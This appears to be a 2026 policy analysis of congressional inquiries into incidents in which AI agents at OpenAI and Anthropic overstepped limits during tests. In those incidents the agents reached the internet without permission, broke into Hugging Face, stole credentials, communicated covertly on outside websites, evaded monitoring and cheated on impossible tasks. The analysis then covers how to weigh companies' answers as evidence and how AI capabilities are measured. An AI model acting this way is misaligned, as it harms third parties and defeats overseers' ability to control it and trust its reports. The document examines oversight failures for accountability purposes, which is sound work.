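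Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI describes the internal model as a prototype that it never intended to release. Neither model was a helpful-only version, as far as the investigators could tell, but OpenAI had turned off some cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol for the test. OpenAI redacted some of the investigators' details about how it had trained and used the internal model, which limits what members of Congress can learn about its other uses.

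According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI also said in its reply that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". It promised to watch more closely which tools its agents use and what steps they take, and said it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. The shutdown system was still a plan, and The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that for now an automatic alert goes to staff, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

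OpenAI did not supply the logs. On September 2 Casar called the response "insufficient" and listed nine matters that remained unanswered:

| What Casar said was missing | What OpenAI or the investigators had disclosed |
|---|---|
| How many times models had reached the internet without permission from training or testing | A footnote mentioning earlier activity in May and June, with no count |
| The reported cases of disconnected monitoring | Nothing from OpenAI to confirm or deny them |
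| How OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the safeguards were in place | No level, date or name |
| How often models in internal use had exceeded their authority in the past year, and whom OpenAI had told | No count |
| Whether OpenAI had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency | No agency named |
| The task and scoring rules given to the agents | Descriptions in both reports, but not the text |
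| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorized action, and how it knew | The METR and Redwood report left open whether there had been similar incidents |
| What happened to the stolen credentials and data | No account of what they kept or where it went |
| Whether OpenAI would guarantee no recurrence, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had such safeguards | Nothing on either point |

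Some of these questions would have been much easier for OpenAI to answer than others. If it followed its own framework, it already had a classification, a date and the name of whoever made the decision. Counting a year of unauthorized actions would have taken more work, starting with deciding what to include. No careful developer could guarantee that an incident would never recur, so OpenAI's silence on that point reveals little. Silence about its plans for self-improving AI would reveal more, because executives can state a policy even when they can't promise a result.

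OpenAI did not name a government agency, and no federal law required it to tell one. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. But The Next Web notes that it is unsettled whether this duty covers the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was never on the market.

### Why Congress did not get the logs

Neither Reuters nor Casar mentions any reason OpenAI gave for withholding the logs. But the company cited intellectual property when it restricted what the outside investigators could publish. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 and had them paraphrase some of the others. A developer might reasonably worry that competitors could learn from a model's raw reasoning. The logs also contained information about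 other companies, and the investigators left out a few search terms because those terms mentioned services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident.

A congressional office would have struggled to use the logs in any case. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using free credits from OpenAI for its models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. Casar had asked for public release, which would have let independent researchers share the work. If a committee could not get the transcripts released, it might ask for its own experts to read them under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI would have difficulty calling this impossible, because it has already given three outsiders unredacted transcripts.

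### Anthropic's reply

The letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), repeated many of the questions to OpenAI and added a few. Anthropic had attributed its incidents partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the tests connected to the internet. Members therefore asked whether Anthropic had checked Irregular's test environment, and why Irregular had not noticed the hacking. Anthropic had also disclosed that a model "tried and failed" to get real money, and members asked how close it had come.

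The best-informed question was about Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. The company had classified them as operational failures rather than alignment failures, on the grounds that its models believed the internet they were using was simulated. According to the letter, the published evidence for this belief appeared to be the models' own written reasoning. Members pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had previously found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behavior. The members asked whether the company had tested the explanation in some other way, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests under changed conditions.

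If Anthropic is right, the incidents mainly show that the test environment was badly set up. If the models' stated belief was not the real reason, they may have been willing to attack organizations they knew to be real, which would be much more worrying.

Anthropic replied on August 24, the day of the deadline. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, starting on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic went looking only after its competitor's disclosure gave it a reason to. In a response dated September 2, Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

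The reply also described how one of the models, Mythos 5, correctly recognized that a step it was considering would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation." Anthropic told Casar that it had run follow-up experiments on what the models believed, but it gave very little information about the results, which members needed to judge the company's explanation.

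Casar said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the 17 questions. Like OpenAI, it withheld its logs and gave no count of the times models in internal use had exceeded their authority. It also did not explain which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, the large number of runs is not very reassuring, because the review could have left out the tests where problems were most likely. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behavior. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. His responses to both companies mention no reason for withholding them.

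By September, Casar could use OpenAI's disclosures to question Anthropic. OpenAI had admitted that an internal team saw its agents communicating without permission in late May, and that nobody had passed the warning to more senior staff. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anything unusual before July 23. He noted that OpenAI had postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable runs until METR finished a review that Anthropic had promised. He also asked for a public report as thorough as OpenAI's and its publication date. Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer the original questions in full.

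### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI had referred Congress to the outside investigators' report, but it had also set many of the terms of their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with the company on July 29, two days before the earliest letter from Congress, so the letters can't have prompted the investigation. METR and Redwood took no payment for the investigation apart from the free credits.

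The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they reported problems with their data, the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received a broader set of 1,196, some of which they had already seen. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially expanded and revised their report after the later visits. If OpenAI had held them to two days, Congress would have received a weaker account.

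OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they saw dated from July 7 or later. This is why Casar complained of a period of two and a half weeks, while Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, complained of a single week. OpenAI said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal system and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible for studying the attack but poor for judging how well the company controls its agents, because they leave out the agents' unauthorized communication in May and the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

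The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the other, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. This was a fair question, and the investigators found that the test had contributed, because a large share of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The finding was also convenient for OpenAI, since it put some of the blame on the test rather than the models.

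METR had earlier published its own outline for such an investigation, and three topics from it were missing from the agreement:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

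Most of the nine matters that Casar and the other House Democrats had asked about fell outside these terms. The three investigators answered the narrower questions they were given well, but they could not tell Congress how many earlier incidents there had been, whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate or what had happened to the stolen data.

OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They could not run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to request data from the company instead of retrieving it themselves. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says it hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike,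 to validate its key findings.

The AI agents that read the transcripts for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not notice them lying but could not rule it out. The investigators were unusually open about these problems and about METR's dependence on good relations with developers. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. A committee with subpoena power does not depend on an invitation, so it can report its findings more bluntly.

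METR wants outside experts who investigate future incidents to have more access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

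### The Senate's questions in September

New evidence soon showed how much the investigation could miss because of its limits. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently communicated through the site for weeks. The Next Web reported that researchers had also found at least ten other sites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

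Blumenthal asked for a list of every site and of every incident in which agents had escaped containment. The researchers who studied the German site suggested that OpenAI had known about it by June, so he asked when the company found out and why it had said nothing. An OpenAI employee had told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. That remark and the posts gave Blumenthal specific claims to ask OpenAI about, which the House Democrats had mostly lacked a month earlier.

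Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether they had seen records covering the whole episode. These questions were a useful check on a report that OpenAI itself was citing. He asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, only weeks after the company's agents had evaded its controls, while disclosing that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. He also wanted to know when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

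Hawley, too, complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, responded publicly to Hawley and Van Hollen by saying that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal appears to have published a reply to his questions by the end of September, although Hawley's deadline was the day after the September 30 hearing that Altman missed.

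The Next Web argued that because OpenAI has published so much about what happened, the useful questions now are why it restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 8, who approved the restart, and whom the team that saw the warning signs in May had told. Answering them would require the internal messages that Hawley requested. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027. Democrats will then also control the House Oversight Committee, on which Casar sits, and its new chair could subpoena the documents Hawley requested and answers to Casar's unanswered questions.

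## How to tell which questions produce useful evidence

The Democratic chairs who take over in January 2027 can choose from many unanswered questions. The two letters that Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in August contain 40 numbered questions and about 60 sub-questions. Some are worth a legal fight, but a committee would learn very little from others even if the companies answered them in full.

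A question to a developer is likely to produce useful evidence if it passes five tests:

1. The company can answer it from records or knowledge it already holds.
2. Someone else can check the answer.
3. A careful developer and a careless one would answer differently.
4. The answer could change the rule that the committee writes.
5. The question names a model, a period and a quantity.

Committee staff can apply most of these without technical training. The third requires knowing how careful developers work, and an outside tester or a former employee could help with that.

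### What auditors count as good evidence

Auditors of government programs face a similar problem, because much of what they know about an organization comes from the organization itself. They follow the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book. Under the evidence rules in GAO's *Requirements*, auditors judge the quality of evidence by its relevance, validity and reliability.

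Evidence is *relevant* if it is logically connected to the issue and matters to it. The fourth test is based on relevance. Evidence is *valid* if it is a reasonable basis for measuring the thing in question. The size of a company's safety team, for example, is a poor measure of whether its agents stay within their limits. The third and fifth tests are mostly about validity. Evidence is *reliable* if repeated measurements give consistent results and someone can verify or support them, as the second test requires.

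The first test draws on GAO's advice about which sources to trust. Original documents are generally better than copies, and an unbiased witness with direct knowledge is generally better than one who is biased or has only partial knowledge. GAO also generally prefers a knowledgeable, unbiased outsider to the managers of the organization under audit. By these standards, a chief executive's testimony about what happened in a test is weak evidence, because he has an interest in the answer and probably heard about the test from someone else. The test logs are much stronger evidence if they are complete.

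According to GAO, a large amount of evidence does not make up for poor quality. OpenAI's reply to Casar pointed him to two reports totaling 128 pages, but he could not find out how the company had classified the models involved.

GAO wrote these standards for evidence that auditors already have or can collect. An auditor who gets a vague answer can return the next day and look at the files. A member of Congress may wait weeks for a single reply, so it makes sense to think about the quality of the evidence before sending the question.

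### How the tests work on real questions

Developers know what is in their own logs, contracts, test results and minutes. They don't know the future, and they may not know much about the rest of the economy, as Ritchie Torres found when he asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about clean energy. For some questions, the company has the raw records but has never added them up. If a developer replies that it has never counted its agents' unauthorized actions, the committee still learns something important about how the developer supervises its agents.

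An answer is easiest to check when two organizations have records of the same event. Casar and colleagues asked whether OpenAI had found the breach before or after Hugging Face detected it. Hugging Face has its own records, so a committee could compare the two accounts. They also asked whether OpenAI had shared information with government agencies, and the agencies can say whether they received any.

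Often only the developer has the records. GAO's auditors then find out what the managers did to make sure their information was right, and may ask them to state in writing that it is accurate and complete. The letter to OpenAI included a similar question about the basis on which the company could say that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. Having to sign a statement of completeness also discourages vagueness.

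To apply the fourth test, staff can write down two plausible answers before they send a question, then draft the clause that each would lead to. For example, they might ask how long a developer uses new models inside the company before release. A rule that applies only from public release starts too late if the answer is months, but the timing matters much less if the developer releases its models almost at once. This question is worth asking because the two answers lead to different clauses. If staff would write the same clause either way, they can leave the question out.

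The letter to OpenAI shows why the fifth test matters. It asked how many times the models in the incidents, or others in the same family, had reached the internet without permission, but gave no period for the count. It also asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had gone outside its authorized boundary, without naming the models. A company could answer both questions truthfully and the committee would still be unable to combine the two numbers.

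The second of these questions was also unclear about what to count. If the system blocks an agent from opening a file it isn't allowed to read, a company might or might not include the attempt. Depending on that choice, an honest total could be three or three million. The letter to Anthropic asked for actions outside the model's authorized "container" rather than its "boundary", although it listed mostly the same examples. If two companies interpreted those words differently, their counts would not be comparable. A better request would define an unauthorized action, separate successful actions from blocked attempts, and use the same wording for every developer.

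### What an answer reveals, in numbers

The third test is the hardest to apply, and an example with invented numbers may help. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious unfixed safety problem. For simplicity, call a developer with such a problem careless and one without it careful. Out of 100 developers, the committee would expect 30 to be careless and 70 careful.

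Suppose 70 of every 100 developers are careful and 30 are careless, and the committee begins by asking each one, "Are you committed to safety?" All the careful developers say yes, and so do 99% of the careless ones, because saying yes takes no effort. Careless developers still make up about 30% of those who said yes, so the committee learns almost nothing from that answer. A "no" would show that a developer is careless, but only about three in every thousand developers would say it.

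Next, the committee asks each developer to count its models' unauthorized actions and to let an outsider audit the count. This time 80% of the careful developers answer fully, but only 20% of the careless ones do. Some careless developers never kept the records, and others don't want to show them. The full answers come from 56 careful developers and 6 careless ones, so a developer that answers fully has about a 10% chance of a serious problem (6 out of 62). The other 14 careful developers and 24 careless ones don't answer fully, so a developer in that group has about a 63% chance (24 out of 38).

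| Response | Careless developers who give it | Careful developers who give it | Chance of a serious problem after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, we are committed to safety" | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Full count | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Refusal to give the count | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Full count, with lawsuits pending | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Refusal, with lawsuits pending | 90% | 70% | 36% |

A response changes the estimate more when one kind of developer is much more likely than the other to give it. In the example, careless developers are four times as likely as careful ones to refuse the count, so a refusal multiplies the odds of a serious problem by four, from 3:7 to 12:7. The same multiplication works from any starting estimate. A committee that began at 10% would end at about 31% after a refusal, which would still be a good reason to look further.

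The example is too simple because it treats a full answer as reassuring whatever the count. Suppose a careful developer's agents take 20 unauthorized actions in a year and its monitoring catches 18, while a careless developer's agents take 200 and its monitoring catches 10. The careless developer would honestly report the lower number. To avoid rewarding companies for not looking for incidents, a committee also has to ask how the company found each one and how much of its agents' activity anyone was monitoring.

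### When lawyers tell everyone to refuse

The last two rows of the table show what happens when careful companies also have a good reason to keep quiet. If a company publishes a count of its agents' break-ins, anyone who wants to sue it can use that count. Liu reports that the advocacy group that sued OpenAI on September 29 relies on California's computer-access law. A list of other times OpenAI's agents entered systems without permission would probably help such a case.

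Government investigators can use the same information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed it about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A day earlier, the Federal Trade Commission was reported to be likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Blumenthal (2026) told the company that the break-in "could be considered a federal crime".

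Suppose legal risk cuts the share of careful developers who give a full count from 80% to 30%, and the share of careless ones from 20% to 10%. Of 100 developers, 49 careful ones and 27 careless ones now refuse. After a refusal, the chance of a serious problem is about 36%, barely above the 30% the committee began with. A full answer is still good evidence that a developer is careful, because careful developers are three times as likely to give one.

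OpenAI and Anthropic both left out the count that House Democrats requested. How much this reveals depends on which set of invented numbers is closer to the truth. California's investigation and the September lawsuit came after both companies had replied, but their lawyers could have anticipated legal trouble. The question's vague wording may also have discouraged an answer. The omissions are a reason to ask again, but weak evidence that either company has more to hide than the other.

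A committee can make refusals more informative by giving careful companies less reason to refuse, for example by taking the count in closed session or agreeing to publish only a total. Companies that still refused would have fewer innocent explanations. Under a subpoena, a company has to produce its records, so their contents reveal more than its willingness to answer. But a subpoena doesn't guarantee a complete answer. Knowles (2026) reports in *Katherine Robertson* that Robertson, an Alabama official, said OpenAI had not turned over everything her state had sought in a subpoena.

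### Eleven questions, graded

The first question in the table below is hypothetical, but a member of Congress could plausibly ask it. CyberScoop reports that Josh Hawley supported his investigation of OpenAI by citing recent warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Members asked the other ten questions, shortened here, in hearings or letters. The grades are judgments, and another reader might change several of them.

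| Question | Company holds the answer | Others can check | Separates careful from careless | Could change a rule | Names model, period and quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chance that AI causes human extinction? (hypothetical) | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Will OpenAI guarantee that no such incident happens again? (Casar and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Has OpenAI considered independent safety evaluations? (John Hickenlooper, 2025) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
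| Is a risk-based approach the best way to regulate AI? (Amy Klobuchar, 2025) | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Why did OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor? (Blumenthal) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| What does OpenAI still not know about the break-in? (Casar and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Does OpenAI use the same models internally for other work, and for what? (Casar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
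| Did OpenAI monitor the agents as closely as in its other pre-release tests? (Casar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| How often in the past year did models in internal use exceed their authority? (Casar and colleagues) | Partly | Yes, with the logs | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| When did the agents reach the internet, and when did OpenAI learn of the break-in? (Casar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
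| How did OpenAI classify the models under its own safety rules, who decided and when, and were the safeguards in place? (Casar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is reporting a belief that nobody can check against a known figure, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to correct the estimate. The answer is also a poor guide to how careful the company is. A careful executive might say 20% because she has thought hard about the danger, while a careless one might say 1%, or might say 20% to advertise how powerful his product is.

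Forecasts of nearer events are more useful because they can be checked sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate that there was about a 50% chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028, and senators will know by 2029 whether it happened. But neither outcome would prove a single 50% forecast wrong, so a committee would need to see his record on many questions. It could also ask what evidence, such as a test result, would make him raise or lower the number, so that members know what to look for.

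The question about what OpenAI still doesn't know is more useful than it may seem. A developer that has investigated an accident carefully will have a list of unanswered questions, while a careless one is more likely to say that it understands everything. Later discoveries can also test the answer. If OpenAI had told Congress in August that nothing important remained unknown, the discovery of its agents' posts on a German website would have proved it wrong within weeks. The letter to Anthropic ended with the same question, and Casar listed it among those the company had not fully answered.

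The strongest question in the table is about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying dangerous models. GAO's standards help explain why. Auditors build a finding from up to four parts: the *criteria* (what should have happened), the *condition* (what did happen), the *cause* of any difference, and its *effect*. In AI, the criteria are usually missing. If a developer reports 40 unauthorized actions in a year, there is no federal standard for judging whether that is good or bad. But OpenAI wrote its own framework, so a committee can compare what the company did with what it said it would do. The drawback is that a company with weak rules will find them easier to follow.

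Another way to get around the missing standard is to ask a company for the evidence behind a claim it has already made. The letter to Anthropic included a request for the evidence, apart from the models' own written reasoning, that supported the company's explanation of its incidents. Anthropic must have had some grounds for the explanation it published, so it could not easily reply that the question was unanswerable. If Anthropic provided the evidence, an outside expert could repeat the analysis.

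A question's grade doesn't predict whether a company will answer it. OpenAI answered most of the questions about the timeline but, according to Casar (2026), not the one about its framework. If a question separates careful companies from careless ones, some companies will have a strong reason not to answer it. Members who judge their staff by the number of replies will therefore get too many easy questions.

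### Three questions rewritten

At the Senate Commerce hearing in May 2025, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI had considered independent safety evaluations. In thezvi's paraphrase, Altman said that the company already used them. A single test by a friendly outsider would make that answer true. Hickenlooper could have asked:

> Which outside organizations tested OpenAI's latest model before its release, for how many days, and with what access? What did OpenAI change because of their findings?

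The testers can confirm the number of days and describe their access. A committee that wants to require outside testing also needs this information to set a minimum. If OpenAI had changed nothing, that might mean the model needed no changes or that the company had ignored the results, so a member would have to ask the testers which.

The House Democrats wanted a guarantee that no careful developer could give. They had also combined it with two other requests, asking in the same numbered item what steps OpenAI was taking and whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself. That let OpenAI answer only the part about steps. A narrower version would be:

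> What has OpenAI changed since July 21 to keep agents off the internet during tests? For each change, give the date it took effect, the share of tests it covers, and the number of times an agent has gotten past it.

The company can answer this version without predicting anything, and a careful developer gets credit for finding failures in its own repairs, as long as members don't treat every reported failure as a scandal.

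Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had released GPT-6 Astra "knowing that it was more capable of evading accountability". The question contains an accusation, so OpenAI could spend its whole answer disputing the accusation or explaining the benefits of the model. In a separate question, Blumenthal asked what steps the company had taken to assess whether technical changes to Astra would affect oversight of its agents. That was better, but a list of steps doesn't include the results. The two could become:

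> Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, how did OpenAI test whether people could monitor it? How did Astra's score compare with the previous model's, and what score would have stopped the release?

The last part is the most useful. If no score would have stopped the release, the tests gave OpenAI information but did not protect anyone from a bad result. If there was such a score, the committee can ask who set it and whether they set it before seeing Astra's results.

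These versions work better as written questions because they are too long for a five-minute turn at a hearing, where a witness could talk about the easiest part until time ran out. A member who wants to use one aloud can ask the first part and keep the others as follow-ups, much as Ruben Gallego did with short questions about whether people could read AI models' reasoning.

### What weak questions are good for

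The tests are meant for questions about a company's conduct and its systems, and they are too strict for a member who wants advice. In 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would write. The question would have failed most of the tests, because Altman's answer was an opinion that nobody could check and it revealed little about whether OpenAI was careful. But it was one of the most productive questions any senator has asked about AI, because Kennedy wanted ideas for a law and Altman proposed a licensing agency.

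A vague question can also produce a statement that people can later hold against the witness. When Altman called government approval "disastrous" in 2025, the commentator Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, compared that with the licensing proposal and asked, "What changed?" He could do this only because Altman had answered a broad question in public two years before. An executive who had told the Senate that the chance of extinction was 10% would also struggle to dismiss stronger safety rules later as a response to science fiction.

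Promises can be useful in the same way, especially if a member follows up. After Anthropic promised a review by METR, Casar asked whether the company would publish the findings in full, and by what date. Answers would turn a vague commitment into one he could check by a set date. If laws against deceptive practices already cover AI developers, as Paul Ohm thinks they may, a company that breaks a specific public promise might face a legal claim, whereas a promise to take safety seriously is too vague to support one.

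A member who asks several witnesses the same broad question may expose a disagreement. When Dusty Johnson asked Jack Clark and Thomas Mahnken whether safety would slow the country down, they disagreed. A committee that had heard only Clark might have concluded that the matter was settled. This works best when the witnesses have different interests, because four executives who all want faster permits may agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

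Dramatic requests also get far more attention than careful ones. Casar sent his questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day as the letter urging Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings. Almost every news story covered only the letter to Johnson, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Public attention may well persuade a reluctant chair to issue a subpoena, so a member in the minority has a good reason to seek it.

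A member's speech can leave a witness no time to answer. At the House hearing on China and AI in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence only after two other subjects, and her time ran out before the witness could respond. Her remarks showed that she took the subject seriously, but the committee learned nothing from the witness about it. A member with five minutes could make the speech and still send a question whose answer can be checked, in writing, the same day.

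### Developers, outside testers and officials

Some good questions produce poor evidence because members ask the wrong person. Only the developer can say who approved a test, how it classified a model, what its safety committee recommended or how much computing power it uses for a project. Kokotajlo could give senators only outside estimates of computing power, and another outsider would also have had to estimate.

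Questions about whether a test can be trusted are better put to someone who did not build the model. At the 2025 China hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi asked Clark whether Claude, given a year of someone's diary, could accurately predict what the person had left out. Clark said it sometimes could. An outside tester could have measured how often and compared Claude with other companies' models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who answered Gallego's question about unreadable reasoning, had less reason to soften his answer than a developer's executive would have had.

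Outside testers are also the right people to ask about a developer's openness. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. A committee should ask METR and Redwood the same question and compare the answers, because both sides know what was requested and how OpenAI responded. GAO advises auditors that testimony is more reliable when people can speak freely. Testers depend on developers for access, so a private interview may be more informative than a hearing the developer is watching.

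The same advice applies to a company's own staff. An OpenAI employee's remark to Time prompted Senator Blumenthal to request a list of incidents. The employee presumably had some direct knowledge and, because the senator's letter gives no name, perhaps less reason to fear the company. But nobody outside could judge the employee's motives or memory. Blumenthal sensibly used the remark as a reason to ask for records that could confirm it.

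Officials have to answer questions about the government's own decisions. In August 2026, Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats pressed the Trump administration about the standards it uses to judge a model's risk to national security, and about an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of models before release (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) raised concerns about the Commerce Department's June 12 order to Anthropic, issued under a rarely used authority. A developer could describe how it experienced such a review or order, but only the department can explain what test it applied and whether it would apply the same test to a competitor.

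For officials, the third test needs a small change, because the aim is to distinguish a capable agency from an incapable one. A member could ask how many models the department tested in the past year, how many days it had with each, and how often its findings changed a release. Both kinds of agency would answer yes to "Is the department monitoring the risks?" The developers have their own records of the tests, so the committee could check the department's answers against them.

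## Evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they improve

To regulate dangerous abilities, a committee has to know which ones current models have and how soon models might gain others. Developers and outside testers can give the committee benchmark scores, measurements of the length of tasks an agent can complete, trials of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and estimates of the share of a developer's own research that AI does. Each of these measures something narrower than what members usually want to know.

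### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The research group Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can compare models only in the middle of its range, because models of different ability all score 0% when the problems are too hard for them and 100% when the problems are too easy. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time in that middle range.

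Researchers combine many benchmarks into one index so they can track progress for longer. Anthropic has an internal index called AECI. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks in 2026 and found that AECI had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

METR's main estimate was that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the problems were, the result ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Nobody knows, however, whether a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities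 generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmarks have no such unit, so a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability.

Leaked test answers make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but it saw the answers to a fifth of the test during training. If it remembers them all, it will score 68%. A committee can ask when the problems were published and whether the tester keeps some problems private.

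The choice of problems can also make benchmarks misleading. Benchmark designers prefer problems that a computer can grade, and developers train models on similar problems by rewarding right answers. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, around the time developers released the first models trained to reason at length. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

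### How long a task an agent can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR hires people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. From these results, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

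The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated *h* at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If *b* were 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the curve would give these chances:

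| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 38 minutes | 95% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

An agent with a 12-hour horizon might therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. This rate is an average, and results varied widely between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group. An agent that usually fails may still be good enough for an attacker,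 who may need only one success, but a hospital could not use it unsupervised.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that an agent can replace 12 hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's human testers are more like new hires who have never seen the project.

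### The latest figures for task length

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a capable model. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

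In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

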